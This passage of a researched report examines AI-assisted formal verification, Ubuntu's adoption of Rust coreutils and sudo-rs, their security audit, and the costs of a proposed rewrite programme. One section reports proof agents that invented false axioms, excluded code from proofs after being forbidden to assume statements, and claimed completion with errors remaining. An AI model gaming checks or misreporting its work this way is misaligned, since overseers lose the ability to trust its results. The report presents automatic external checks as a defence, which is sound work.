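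| Kaashoek and Zeldovich: xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly in a teaching kernel | No crashes or corruption; correct output for some commands | 102 days | Detailed plan, long prompts and much of the design of the intermediate layers |
| Philipp | About 78,000 lines of Ada, nearly all new | Mostly the absence of run-time errors | €150 for three modules | 16 hours of supervision for the three modules |

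Results are weaker when an agent has to fit its work into someone else's large proof. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that proved 23 previously unverified functions in part of a Rust kernel but solved only 51.0% of its benchmark tasks drawn from whole repositories. However, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that a general coding agent proved all 318 lemmas (intermediate results) in an existing Rocq library, where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight. People had already written the statements of those lemmas, so the agent did not have to make the hardest decisions.

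Benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well AI can verify deployed software. On one set of 77 small algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, according to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), whose own system reached 62.3% in Lean. Results therefore depend heavily on the verification tool and the software around the model. Several established benchmarks are already close to saturation, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), which introduces a harder set of 2,045 programs. Benchmark tasks usually come with a finished specification for one short program, whereas in a library, dozens of files depend on one another's specifications, and a change that completes one proof can break another. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports this problem even for published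 algorithms, where proving each part separately did not guarantee that the whole program would verify.

### Agents that reported proofs they did not have

An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had made up. Ten of these axioms were false, including one that amounted to claiming that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the library's curve. Another five proofs worked locally but broke other modules. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had made up axioms where it was able to write proofs.

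Philipp had the same problem. An agent that could not prove some statements set the prover to assume them and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent started excluding code from the proof.

Sun and colleagues fixed the problem with automatic checks outside the agent's control. After each round, a script confirms that the specification is unchanged, that no new axioms have appeared and that neighbouring modules still verify. In the early run, the one rule with such a check held for all 451 rounds, while the agent broke two rules that existed only in its instructions. A run of the same model without these checks or the rest of their software cost $1,117, and the model claimed to have finished while seven errors remained. The checks catch only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of, but any programme that pays for proofs would need similar ones, and a list of the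 axioms behind each result.

### Who pays for proofs?

Most of the known public money comes from DARPA. Its PROVERS programme develops tools that let ordinary software engineers use formal methods and that reduce the work of repairing proofs, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. BAE Systems has a $6 million PROVERS contract. Another PROVERS project builds on seL4 with partners that include Collins Aerospace and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications*. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a planned 18-month DARPA programme that would make several awards of up to $3 million each and whose products would include a guide to best practices. These programmes aim to produce better tools and demonstrations, mainly for defence, and none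 aims to prove a list of open-source libraries correct.

Proof plays an even smaller part in the Great Refactor. Bradley and Sastry budget for three formal verification experts among 43 staff, at $220,000 a year each. With benefits and taxes, they would cost about $4.6 million over five years, less than 5% of the total budget. If the target of 100 million lines meant about 450 libraries, each library would get about eight working days of one expert's time. That might be enough to check a specification for a simple parser, but not to write one for a network protocol.

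Since the essay appeared, the xv6 proof has shown that experts with AI can verify C directly, which weakens the argument that it must first be translated into Rust. Rust still has a practical advantage after the proof is finished, because its compiler rechecks memory safety whenever the code changes, while a proof about C usually needs repair after each change.

### Flaws outside the proof

Bugs in verified software turn up in the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

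Some of these bugs were serious. In one system, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a record, and the server would run it. In another, the developers had assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. A bug in one system's verification tools could make them accept an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. The weak points usually amounted to a few hundred lines, and the researchers' testing tool caught 13 of the 16 bugs found elsewhere. The three systems were research prototypes, so the count is little guide to how many flaws a mature product would have, but the location of the bugs does show where to test.

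A test on AI-written code gave a similar result. A general-purpose AI model converted the compression library zlib to Lean. According to *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), the main theorem about the converted code is that decompressing any compressed data under one gibibyte returns the original. The theorem is easy to understand, but a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The library's ordinary tests are needed to show that the output is in zlib's format.

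*Who Watches the Watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher had Claude attack this library overnight with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The most serious bug it found was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that ships with every compiled Lean program. Claude could also exhaust the program's memory through its archive reader, which nobody had verified.

Errors in a specification are harder to isolate because the proof still succeeds. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula that derives SSH's encryption keys. The prover accepted the code because nobody had specified the formula, and the error appeared only when the program failed to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH. Published test data revealed that an encoder in another module was right for the smallest version of an algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. A proof that a function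 gives correct results also doesn't show how long the function takes to run, and attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from timing. Philipp's proofs and those of Sun and colleagues don't cover timing.

### Proving less than everything

These limits matter most for full specifications. A programme for hundreds of libraries could start with a much weaker property, that the code never reads outside its bounds, overflows a number or halts on an error. This property is nearly the same for every library, and stating it doesn't require describing what the library is for. Philipp's agents proved it for most of their 78,000 lines. Proving it for a Rust library would remove the crashes that still happen when the compiler's checks stop a bad access, including the one in `payload`, but it wouldn't catch swapped bytes.

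Proving new code equivalent to existing code also avoids writing a specification by hand, because the old program serves as one. A proof would cover every input, not just the samples that differential testing tries. ForCLift, the University of Wisconsin–Madison project, aims to produce such proofs for aerospace, automotive and defence software. But a program proven equivalent to the old one would keep its logic flaws, such as Exim's command injection.

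There is also less evidence for equivalence proofs than for proofs that code has no run-time errors. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to prove fast assembly code equivalent to functions written in Lean. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several AI models could extend it further. Proofs that code has no run-time errors already exist for tens of thousands of lines, so they are the better ones to pursue first, starting with parsers that read untrusted data.

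Maintainers would then have to keep the proofs working. Sun and colleagues call it a pressing open question whether AI-written proofs remain maintainable as a library changes. Cheap AI makes it easier to redo a proof than to understand one, and a project could have an agent repair its proofs after each change. But when a repair fails, someone has to decide whether the new code is wrong or the specification is out of date, and a volunteer who has never read a specification would struggle to tell.

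## Do Linux distributions adopt the safer replacements, and who maintains them?

Rewriting a program or proving it correct protects people only once they install the result. Most Linux users get their system tools from a distribution, whose developers decide which version of each program to include. Canonical's Ubuntu is the best test of whether distributions will accept Rust replacements, because it has made Rust versions of two basic sets of C tools its default.

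One set is GNU coreutils, small commands for everyday jobs such as copying (`cp`), moving (`mv`) and removing (`rm`) files. Installers, backup jobs and many scripts depend on them. The uutils project has rewritten them in Rust. The other tool is sudo, which lets a user run a command with administrator rights, and its Rust counterpart is sudo-rs. Programmers started uutils long before AI could translate code, so Ubuntu's experience is evidence about adoption, not about AI translation.

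### Three releases and three late commands

Jon Seager of Canonical announced Ubuntu's move to Rust tools on 12 March 2025 and wanted them in place for the long-term version of April 2026. Canonical publishes a long-term version every second April and gives it five years of standard maintenance, while the other April and October versions get nine months of support. LWN quotes Seager's main reason as "the enhanced resilience and safety that is more easily achieved with Rust ports". Canonical did not claim that the GNU tools were outdated or unsafe.

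Ubuntu tried the replacements in version 25.10, released in October 2025. Sudo-rs became the default first and uutils followed, according to Phoronix's *Ubuntu 25.10 Proceeding With Its Rust Coreutils Transition*. Coreutils was harder to replace than an ordinary package because Ubuntu classes it as essential. Ubuntu's *Migration to rust-coreutils in 25.10* explains that an essential package must work as soon as the installer unpacks it and must not contain a file that another essential package contains. The engineers also wanted users to be able to go back to the GNU version.

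In the LWN comment *uutils is doing well, but needs to be carefully managed*, pixelbeat (2025) pointed out that the switch was still incomplete, as Ubuntu 25.10 used the GNU versions of "scary" commands such as `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. The commenter wanted Canonical to replace them sooner, so that any bug that corrupted data would show up before the long-term release.

Canonical kept the GNU versions of all three in Ubuntu 26.04. An outside security audit had found problems in uutils, and eight were still open on 22 April 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Ubuntu 26.10 completa la svolta Rust*. IT之家's *Ubuntu 26.10 正式发布* attributes the delay to compatibility. But *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) summarises Canonical's own explanation that the Rust versions had race conditions, which are timing flaws that an attacker can exploit.

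The Rust `cp` returned on 17 August, according to the Russian report *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026), and Ubuntu 26.10 came out on 15 October with uutils as the default for every command. The full switch took 19 months from Seager's announcement, even though uutils already existed. Ubuntu 26.10 is supported only until July 2027, and Canonical still recommends 26.04 to users who put stability first, as most hospitals and utilities do. The next long-term version is due in 2028.

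### How closely do the new tools match the old?

The uutils developers run GNU's coreutils test suite on their own versions, and the table shows how many tests uutils passed. Figures for the older versions come from uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.0.26 Release* and *Rust Coreutils 0.0.30 Release*, and those for 0.5.0 to 0.9.0 come from uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release* and the notes published with it. The last two rows come from Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility* and *Rust Coreutils 0.13 Reaches 96% GNU Compatibility*.

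| uutils version | Tests passed | Tests in the suite | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.26 | 447 | 612 | 73.0% |
| 0.0.30 | 507 | 617 | 82.2% |
| 0.5.0 | 566 | 645 | 87.8% |
| 0.6.0 | 622 | 646 | 96.3% |
| 0.8.0 (in Ubuntu 26.04) | 630 | 665 | 94.7% |
| 0.9.0 | 625 | 690 | 90.6% |
| 0.10 | 645 | 690 | 93.5% |
| 0.13 | 684 | 707 that ran | 96.7% |

The share fell in version 0.9.0, after GNU's developers had added 25 tests. uutils attributes the fall to the new tests and says that nothing that used to work had broken. But the new tests don't explain all of the fall, because failures rose by 35 and passes fell by five, so at least five tests that version 0.8.0 had passed must have stopped passing. GNU's developers may have made some existing tests stricter, which would fit the project's account, but the release notes don't include this reason. The 0.13 figure leaves out tests that did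 not run, so it looks slightly better than it would under the older counting method.

Passing 95% of the tests also doesn't mean 95% of scripts will work. GNU's developers wrote the suite to check their own program, and it covers only the cases they thought of. During work on version 0.13, uutils contributors sent 82 changes to the GNU project, most of which added tests for cases the suite had missed.

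One missed case in the Rust version of `date` disrupted Ubuntu 25.10's automatic check for updates, IlSoftware.it reports. The check relied on `date` to find when a file had last changed, and `date` returned the wrong result. The bug interfered with the delivery of security fixes, although Canonical had adopted the Rust tools to improve security.

Other faults were similarly obscure. The uutils developers described such small differences as "exactly what breaks a script that has worked for twenty years". pixelbeat noted that all the uutils commands mishandled SIGPIPE, the signal a program receives when nothing is reading its output any more. A user commenting on Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reported that installing a program into the system folder `/sbin` with the Rust `install` command destroyed the link from that name to the folder's real location. In September 2026 the uutils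 developers released version 0.12 to fix the bugs that Ubuntu had asked them to fix first. According to Phoronix's *Rust Coreutils 0.12 Released With Fixes Sought By Ubuntu*, `rm` had crashed on very deeply nested folders, and `install` could lose data when several copies ran at once.

Ubuntu's build system turned out to be a good test of uutils. Ubuntu's developers made the package needed to compile software depend on uutils, so thousands of other packages run the Rust commands whenever Ubuntu's servers build them. In a forum post mostly about moving version 0.8.0 into the release, one developer mentioned that a package for managing file permissions would not build, possibly because of a uutils bug. He had found the problem too late to fix it.

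Some differences between sudo-rs and the original sudo affect security directly. Administrators write rules that list which commands each user may run. Root.cz's *Utilita sudo-rs v Ubuntu 26.04 není plně kompatibilní s původním sudo* reports that sudo-rs does not accept square brackets in these rules. With the original sudo, `backup[1-3]` would allow a user to run only backups 1 to 3. In sudo-rs, the administrator has to write three rules or use `backup*`, which would also allow `backup-delete`. Chris Siebenmann, whose criticism the article describes, also complained that the documentation doesn't make such differences clear enough. An administrator in a hurry could give users more power than before.

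### Were any of the 44 advisories about memory?

Ubuntu's security reviewers must approve any package that Ubuntu installs by default. Their first review of uutils raised serious concerns, so Canonical hired Zellic, a security research firm. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive commands and reported 73 issues. Seven were critical, according to the summary quoted in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026). Zellic's auditors reported another 40 issues in the remaining commands by March and wrote 30 of the fixes themselves. Canonical then published 44 advisories, each with a CVE number.

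Blog posts have repeated the claim that none of the 44 CVEs in uutils was a memory-safety flaw. Mitchell (2026), for example, writes in *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* that "not one" was. Endler, in *44 CVEs in uutils*, writes instead that Rust's compiler and the usual checking tools caught none of them. The uutils developers are more cautious and describe "many" of the 44 as differences in behaviour from GNU rather than memory-safety issues.

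The advisories suggest that the stronger claim is probably right, but they don't quite prove it, so the developers' "many" is the safer wording. Debian's security tracker page, *rust coreutils*, lists all 44. Nine of the descriptions name a race between checking and using a file, and eight name a logic error. The rest describe wrong behaviour, such as a `comm` command that silently corrupts data and a `dd` command that hides errors. None mentions a memory error, but the tracker cuts each description off after a line.

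At least nine of the advisories concern `cp`, `mv` or `rm`, which is consistent with Canonical's decision to hold those three back. Funk points out that Canonical's announcement used bold type to say that uutils had resolved the vast majority of the 113 issues.

The total of 44 does not show that uutils is less secure than GNU coreutils, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look, and auditors spent about four months looking. The GNU tools have memory flaws too. One advisory in a list from AMD concerns GNU's `sort`, which could read memory just before the start of a buffer and crash or leak data. Rust's checks would prevent that read.

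Removing such flaws brings only a modest gain, though. That `sort` flaw scored 4.4 out of 10 for severity, and uutils' *Security Policy* notes that the commands offer no network service for a remote attacker to reach. Rewriting the parsers that Bradley and Sastry prioritize would do more good.

The audit is also the best evidence so far for Garriga's objection that old code contains years of small fixes. `chroot` confines a program to one folder and everything below it. The uutils version entered the folder before it finished looking up user identities, so the lookup could depend on files that someone else controlled. The developers now do the lookup first. They also had to make the file where `nohup` saves a program's output readable only by its owner. Rewriters can easily get the order of two steps or the permissions on a file wrong, because a test that compares visible output will pass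 either way.

### The flaw Rust cannot see

The races that held back `cp`, `mv` and `rm` have the name TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". This short Rust function contains one:

```rust
fn save(path: &Path, data: &[u8]) -> io::Result<()> {
    if fs::symlink_metadata(path)?.is_file() {
        fs::write(path, data)?;
    }
    Ok(())
}
```

The second line checks that `path` names an ordinary file and not a symbolic link, which only points to another file. The third line writes the data. Both lines pass the operating system a name, which it looks up separately each time.

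If an administrator's script runs this function in a folder where other users can create files, an attacker can delete the file just after the check and replace it with a link of the same name that points to the system's password file. The program, running with administrator rights, then overwrites the password file. The attacker has only a moment to make the swap, but if the script runs every night, they get many attempts.

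Rust's compiler accepts this code because its ownership rules cover the program's own memory, but not files on disk, which other programs can change. To remove the race, a programmer opens the file once, tells the operating system to refuse links, and then checks and writes through the file descriptor. The descriptor is a number the system assigns to an open file, and it keeps referring to that file even if somebody changes what the name points to. Mitchell recommends this approach, and the uutils developers built a new copying module around it.

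The uutils project included code to walk through folders safely, but it worked only on Linux and left macOS and FreeBSD exposed, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026). The page lists the flaw's severity as 3.6 out of 10. Attackers generally need an account on the machine to exploit such flaws, so most are not emergencies.

APT, which downloads and installs packages on Debian and Ubuntu, had a similar but more dangerous flaw. When a download failed and APT tried again, an attacker in control of the network connection could swap the package after APT had checked it, and the attacker's package would run with full administrator rights. Root.cz's *Chyba v APT umožňuje vyměnit v Debianu a Ubuntu ověřený balíček* reports that the retry setting needed for the attack had been on by default since Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04. APT is mostly written in C++, but a faithful Rust translation would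 have had the same flaw.

### Debian's choices and the objections to Rust

Debian, which supplies most of Ubuntu's packages, offers uutils as an option but keeps GNU coreutils as the default. It has been bolder with APT. In October 2025 Julian Andres Klode, who works on APT and carried out Ubuntu's coreutils switch, told Debian's developers that APT would require Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. He wanted memory-safe code for unpacking packages and verifying signatures. If a version of Debian was for a type of processor without a working Rust compiler, its maintainers had six months to get one or discontinue that version.

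Users who dislike uutils can return to the GNU commands, but they can't comfortably run Debian without Debian's package manager. Debian's volunteers support some old or rare processors that Rust's developers do not, so putting a safer parser written in Rust into the package manager could end all updates for machines that use them.

Rust can cause problems even on hardware it supports. Debian's *unstable changelog* (2026) records that the uutils build on s390x, IBM's mainframe processor, exceeded a 150-minute inactivity limit. Sylvestre Ledru, who prepares the package, turned off some compiler optimisation and skipped the test suite on that processor. He also reduced optimisation on all 32-bit machines. Skipping the tests on mainframes is a poor compromise, because they run much of the banking software that the hardening proposals are meant to protect.

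Program size matters on small devices. The uutils developers have shrunk even `true` and `false`, which only report success or failure, by removing the library that reads their command-line options.

Users on Ubuntu's forum raised two more objections when Seager announced his plan, one of them about the licence. GNU coreutils uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the source code on the same terms. Some people contributed to GNU software because of that requirement. Uutils uses the MIT licence, which lets a company keep its changes private. An AI translation of a GPL library, however, would probably have to keep the GPL, because copyright law generally treats a translation as derived from the original.

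The other objection is that Rust programmers reuse many small packages from a public registry, and an attacker who took over one of them could put malicious code into every program that uses it. A user who inspected the uutils source for Ubuntu 26.04 counted 523 entries in its dependency list and 409 packages copied into the source archive. The finished program contains fewer, because such lists usually include packages for testing and for other operating systems. Zellic's report excluded the build process and Ubuntu's packaging. The user asked whether anyone had audited the dependencies, but nobody in the discussion answered.

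Canonical has begun recording which packages each Rust program contains. Its trial included sudo-rs but not uutils, because Ubuntu builds uutils in an unusual way. The records show whether a program contains a package with a known flaw, but they cannot reveal a new backdoor.

The developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, have taken a more cautious route. Version 263 adds Rust only in new programs at the edge of the system, and these are optional when building systemd, according to Linux Journal's *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*. The developers will keep maintaining the C code. This approach resembles Google's in Android and avoids most of the objections, but it does not remove flaws already in the C code.

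### Who does the upkeep?

Uutils depends on volunteers, donations and occasional grants. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for some of the work on an early version, according to uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.0.25 Release*, and the developers still use their release notes to ask for sponsors to cover running costs. The project attracts newcomers, with 41 first-time contributors to version 0.6.0 and 30 to version 0.9.0. But it relies heavily on a few people, including Ledru, who leads the project and also prepares its Debian package. The developers had to take over a small library for testing prime numbers because their `factor` command needs it.

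Canonical's contribution has been larger and more targeted. It paid for the audit and assigned staff from two of its teams to work with the project. Those staff have a reason to continue because Ubuntu now depends on uutils. A grant to a rewriting organisation would not by itself create such a lasting interest.

Fixes reach users more slowly than the project's frequent releases suggest. The uutils developers fix only the latest version and refer users of older versions to their distribution. But distributions seldom put a new version of a program into a stable release, because it can break something. An Ubuntu developer explained in the discussion of the audit that Canonical normally copies only specific, high-impact fixes into a finished release. Ubuntu 26.04 contains version 0.8.0, although Ubuntu (2026) had announced 0.7.0, and uutils has since reached 0.13. For five years, Canonical will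 have to adapt fixes written for newer code to the version it shipped.

Debian had fixed all 44 flaws in its development versions but none in its two stable releases. Few Debian users are at risk, because Debian doesn't install uutils by default. In Ubuntu, the folder-walking flaw was still unfixed when support for 25.10 ended, and it remains unfixed in 24.04. That flaw hardly matters on Linux, but fixes for a serious one would go through the same process.

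GNU's developers still maintain the C original. They released versions 9.10, 9.11 and 9.12 in 2026, and each can change behaviour that uutils has to match. Ubuntu keeps the GNU commands in a separate package, under names such as `gnuls`, and Ubuntu (2025) says it runs its package tests against both versions. GNU coreutils 9.10 entered Debian on 26 February 2026, a week after Ubuntu stopped importing packages for 26.04, so the three commands that Canonical had held back from the switch to uutils for safety came from an older GNU version.

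Keeping both versions takes more work, but uutils has benefited from it. Users can switch back to the GNU version, developers can test uutils with the GNU test suite, and bugs found in one version lead to fixes in the other, including fixes to GNU's `tail` and `fmt`. A Rust replacement for a library whose only maintainer had left would have none of these benefits.

### What a publicly funded rewrite would have to do

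Ubuntu's experience suggests that engineers should talk to the people who run a distribution before writing any code, because they can explain rules that the library's documentation leaves out, such as the requirements for essential packages. Ubuntu's *[MIR] rust-coreutils*, the request to admit uutils to Ubuntu's main set of packages, notes a problem that engineers would be unlikely to anticipate, which is that uutils stores its translated messages in a format Ubuntu's translation service can't read.

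The engineers would then run the original's tests on the replacement, add new tests to the original project, and rebuild other packages in the distribution with the replacement installed. Running the existing tests takes the least work, but a library that passes them can still break programs that rely on undocumented behaviour. Rebuilding the packages that depend on the library would find some of those programs before users did.

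The next step is an outside audit that also covers the dependencies, with funding to fix problems as well as find them. Zellic's 30 fixes saved the volunteers a good deal of work. The auditors should focus on race conditions, permissions and other behaviour that Rust does not check, because most of the problems auditors found in uutils were of this kind.

The distribution could then offer the replacement as an option, make it the default in a short-lived release, and move it into a long-term release only after users had time to report problems. Canonical did this and could still leave three commands unreplaced. Replacing only part of a library would be harder, because a program usually loads one version of the whole library and cannot take some functions from the C version and the rest from the Rust version. Engineers would need to choose smaller libraries or divide large ones along existing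 boundaries.

Users also need to be able to switch back to the C version for as long as the distribution supports the release, so somebody has to keep that version patched. Ubuntu 26.04 will receive standard maintenance until 2031. A focused research organisation that ran for three years from 2027 would close in 2030, so it would have to pay a distribution or a maintainer in advance to patch the C version after that.

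## What would it cost?

The Great Refactor has a five-year budget of $98.15 million, and Bradley and Sastry estimate that it would save about $2 billion. They publish most of their assumptions, so readers can recalculate both numbers. The budget doesn't include maintenance of the new libraries after the rewriting organisation closes, which somebody would have to pay for.

### The Great Refactor's budget

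Bradley and Sastry plan for 43 staff. Fifteen Rust engineers would check the translations for $200,000 a year each, and five AI engineers would earn $350,000–500,000 each. Five security engineers, three formal verification experts and five engineers who run the computing systems would each earn $220,000. Five people would help projects adopt the new libraries and five would manage the organisation, all at $200,000. Salaries come to about $10 million a year. With another 40% for benefits and taxes, staff would cost $69.9 million over five years.

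The target of 100 million lines equals about 450 libraries, if each is the median size of the C projects in DARPA's contest. The table shows each cost per line and per library.

| Item | Five-year cost | Per line | Per library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $69.9 million | 70 cents | $155,000 |
| AI services | $5 million | 5 cents | $11,000 |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million | 10 cents | $22,000 |
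| Outside attack testing and bug bounties | $5 million | 5 cents | $11,000 |
| Administration | $8.25 million | 8 cents | $18,000 |
| Total | $98.15 million | 98 cents | $218,000 |

Bradley and Sastry ask the government for $100 million in one place and $50–75 million in another, with companies providing 30–40% of the total. If the government and the companies both gave the minimum suggested, the organisation would be nearly $19 million short. To get the whole programme, the government should plan to pay about $69 million, the amount left if companies cover 30%.

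### Is five cents of AI use enough for a line?

Bun's port cost 31 cents a line, compared with 2 cents for Intel's untested translation of libgit2. At Bun's rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, six times the budget.

Sumner's usage figures help explain the difference. His agents wrote 690 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and produce), or about 880 for each line of Rust in the finished program, although a line takes only ten or fifteen. The agents also reread 72 billion tokens of stored text. Most of the money therefore went on reviewing, correcting and rereading code, and neglected libraries would need at least as much of that work. The $165,000 bill leaves out the 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge and the constant fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes.

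AI prices may fall far enough for $5 million to suffice. Even if they don't, another $26 million would not make a programme of this size unaffordable. The cost of human checking is much harder to estimate.

### How fast can engineers check translated code?

Fifteen engineers working for five years would each have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year. If an engineer can read code closely for four hours a day, 230 days a year, that means 1,450 lines an hour, or 24 a minute.

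A common rule of thumb among software engineers is that reviewers miss many more bugs when they read more than about 400 lines an hour. That rule is for ordinary changes to familiar code. Someone checking a translation has to read the C as well as the Rust, so 200 lines of Rust an hour is more realistic. At that speed, reading everything once would take about 540 engineer-years, or 109 engineers for five years. At the salaries in the budget, this would cost $152 million, compared with the $21 million set aside for these engineers.

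Careful human reading would cost about $1.52 a line. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would take three engineer-years, or $1.57 a line at the same salaries. His estimate is a guess, and he is pleased with the AI port, but it suggests that carefully reading every line would use up nearly all the savings from AI translation. The Great Refactor is cheap only if automatic tests replace most of that reading.

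Recent ports show that one person can sometimes keep up the required pace. Sumner's port went from first commit to public preview in about nine weeks, a rate of roughly 3 million lines a year, and GitHub's port moved at a similar rate. Kling's more cautious port of part of Ladybird ran at about 650,000 lines a year, half of what the budget requires. The Great Refactor's engineers would also need time to learn unfamiliar code, because each would start on a new library about every two months.

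Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt has set an even higher target. Slashdot's *Microsoft To Replace All C/C++ Code With Rust By 2030* quotes his goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", nine times the Great Refactor's pace. Four days later, Hunt described his team's work as a research project and denied that Microsoft was rewriting Windows in Rust with AI, according to *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*. His target therefore doesn't show that engineers can work that fast.

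Rust code seems quicker to review. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes and need about 20% fewer revisions. But Google's engineers made these changes to a system they know, and a 25% reduction would not close a sevenfold gap.

### Where the $2 billion comes from

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing 100 million lines of code would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that the resulting incidents cost an average of $4.8 million each, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. They don't state how many vulnerabilities the code contains, but the number can be inferred from their other figures.

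On the simplest reading, removing a memory flaw saves the cost of fixing it plus the expected cost of an attack:

0.5% × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

Only 70% of vulnerabilities are memory flaws, so the average saving per vulnerability is $18,900. Dividing $2 billion by that gives about 106,000 vulnerabilities, slightly more than one per 1,000 lines. Bradley and Sastry may well have assumed exactly one per 1,000 lines, since 100,000 vulnerabilities give $1.89 billion, which rounds to $2 billion. If they instead subtracted the $3,000 as a cost, the code would have to contain about 136,000 vulnerabilities. The calculations below use 100,000, including 70,000 memory flaws.

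### Does old code have a flaw in every 1,000 lines?

Google (2022) gives some support for that density, reporting a historical rate of more than one vulnerability per 1,000 lines in many of Android's C and C++ components, with media code as its example. Media code processes untrusted files, so it is among the riskiest code in the system and researchers search it intensively. Vander Stoep gives a similar rate for memory flaws in Android's C and C++ code generally.

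These rates count flaws that people found over the code's history, and many of those flaws are gone. If the code is five years old, the reductions described earlier (7.4-fold for Google's software, 3.4-fold for open-source projects) leave 9,500 to 20,600 memory flaws instead of 70,000.

Anthropic's search of open-source code supports the same conclusion. By late May 2026 its model had listed about 23,000 candidate flaws of all kinds in more than 1,000 projects, or an average of at most about 23 per project. At one flaw per 1,000 lines, a library of median size would have about 220. The comparison is rough, because many of those projects may be small or written in safe languages and the model surely missed some flaws, but the gap is nearly tenfold.

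### How many flaws do attackers use?

Half a percent looks low compared with published figures. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the entries published in that period. The rate was 1.3% for flaws that researchers had found with AI.

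But these percentages describe flaws that somebody has found and published. Most hidden flaws in old code have been neither found nor published, and attackers can't exploit a flaw they don't know about. According to VulnCheck, only 126 of Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings had become catalogue entries, and attackers had exploited one. That is 0.8% of the published flaws but 0.004% of all the findings. The second percentage will rise as Anthropic discloses more, and attackers with similar models will find some of these flaws themselves. The share of hidden flaws that attackers exploit is therefore probably below 0.5% today and rising.

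The total number of attacks is another check. If attackers exploit 0.5% of 70,000 memory flaws, they exploit 350. VulnCheck added 884 flaws in all kinds of software to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. If memory errors caused about 18% of those, as in MITRE's analysis of CISA's smaller catalogue, attackers exploit about 160 memory flaws a year worldwide. The Great Refactor would have to prevent more than two years' worth of these, though its libraries account for only part of the total. Bradley and Sastry don't say over what period their savings would accrue, and it could take decades.

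### What does an exploited flaw cost?

The $4.8 million is close to a widely quoted average. IBM (2026) puts the mean cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations, with higher averages in financial services ($6.3 million) and energy ($5.2 million). Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which analyses publicly reported incidents, gives a median loss of almost $3 million and about $32 million for extreme cases. The mean is the right figure for estimating total savings because a few very large losses make up much of the total, although the median is a better guide to what a typical victim loses.

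Bradley and Sastry seem to assume that each exploited flaw causes one incident, which understates the damage from flaws in shared code. By the estimate they cite, cleaning up after Heartbleed alone cost at least $500 million, as much as 100 average breaches. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 incidents that each affected many organisations and found a median loss of $90 million, against about $200,000 for a typical incident. These were unusually large events, so $90 million is far too high for the average library flaw, but $4.8 million, the cost of an average breach, may be too low.

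Removing a memory flaw prevents a loss only if the attacker doesn't then succeed another way. Stolen passwords and other credentials are the most common way in, accounting for 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade, according to Cyentia Institute. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to switch methods, but they don't reduce their estimated savings to allow for it.

In the table, one assumption changes at a time. The cost of a fix matters least because, at $3,000, it is only a ninth of the saving per flaw.

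| Assumption changed | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| None | $1.9 billion |
| The code has lost flaws over five years | $260–560 million |
| Attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws | $4.9 billion |
| An incident costs $3 million | $1.3 billion |
| A fix costs $5,000 | $2.0 billion |
| Half of users never install the Rust version | $0.9 billion |
| Half of attackers find another way in | $1.1 billion |
| Each exploited flaw costs $90 million across all victims | $32 billion |

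Combining these changes gives a saving of between about $130 million and $1.5 billion. At the low end, the code has aged as fast as Google's, half of users install the new version and the other assumptions are unchanged. At the high end, the code has aged at the slower open-source rate, attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, each breach costs IBM's average figure and everyone installs the new version. Both ends still count one victim per flaw, so a single flaw on the scale of Heartbleed could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

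### Operation Patchlight's $2.4 billion

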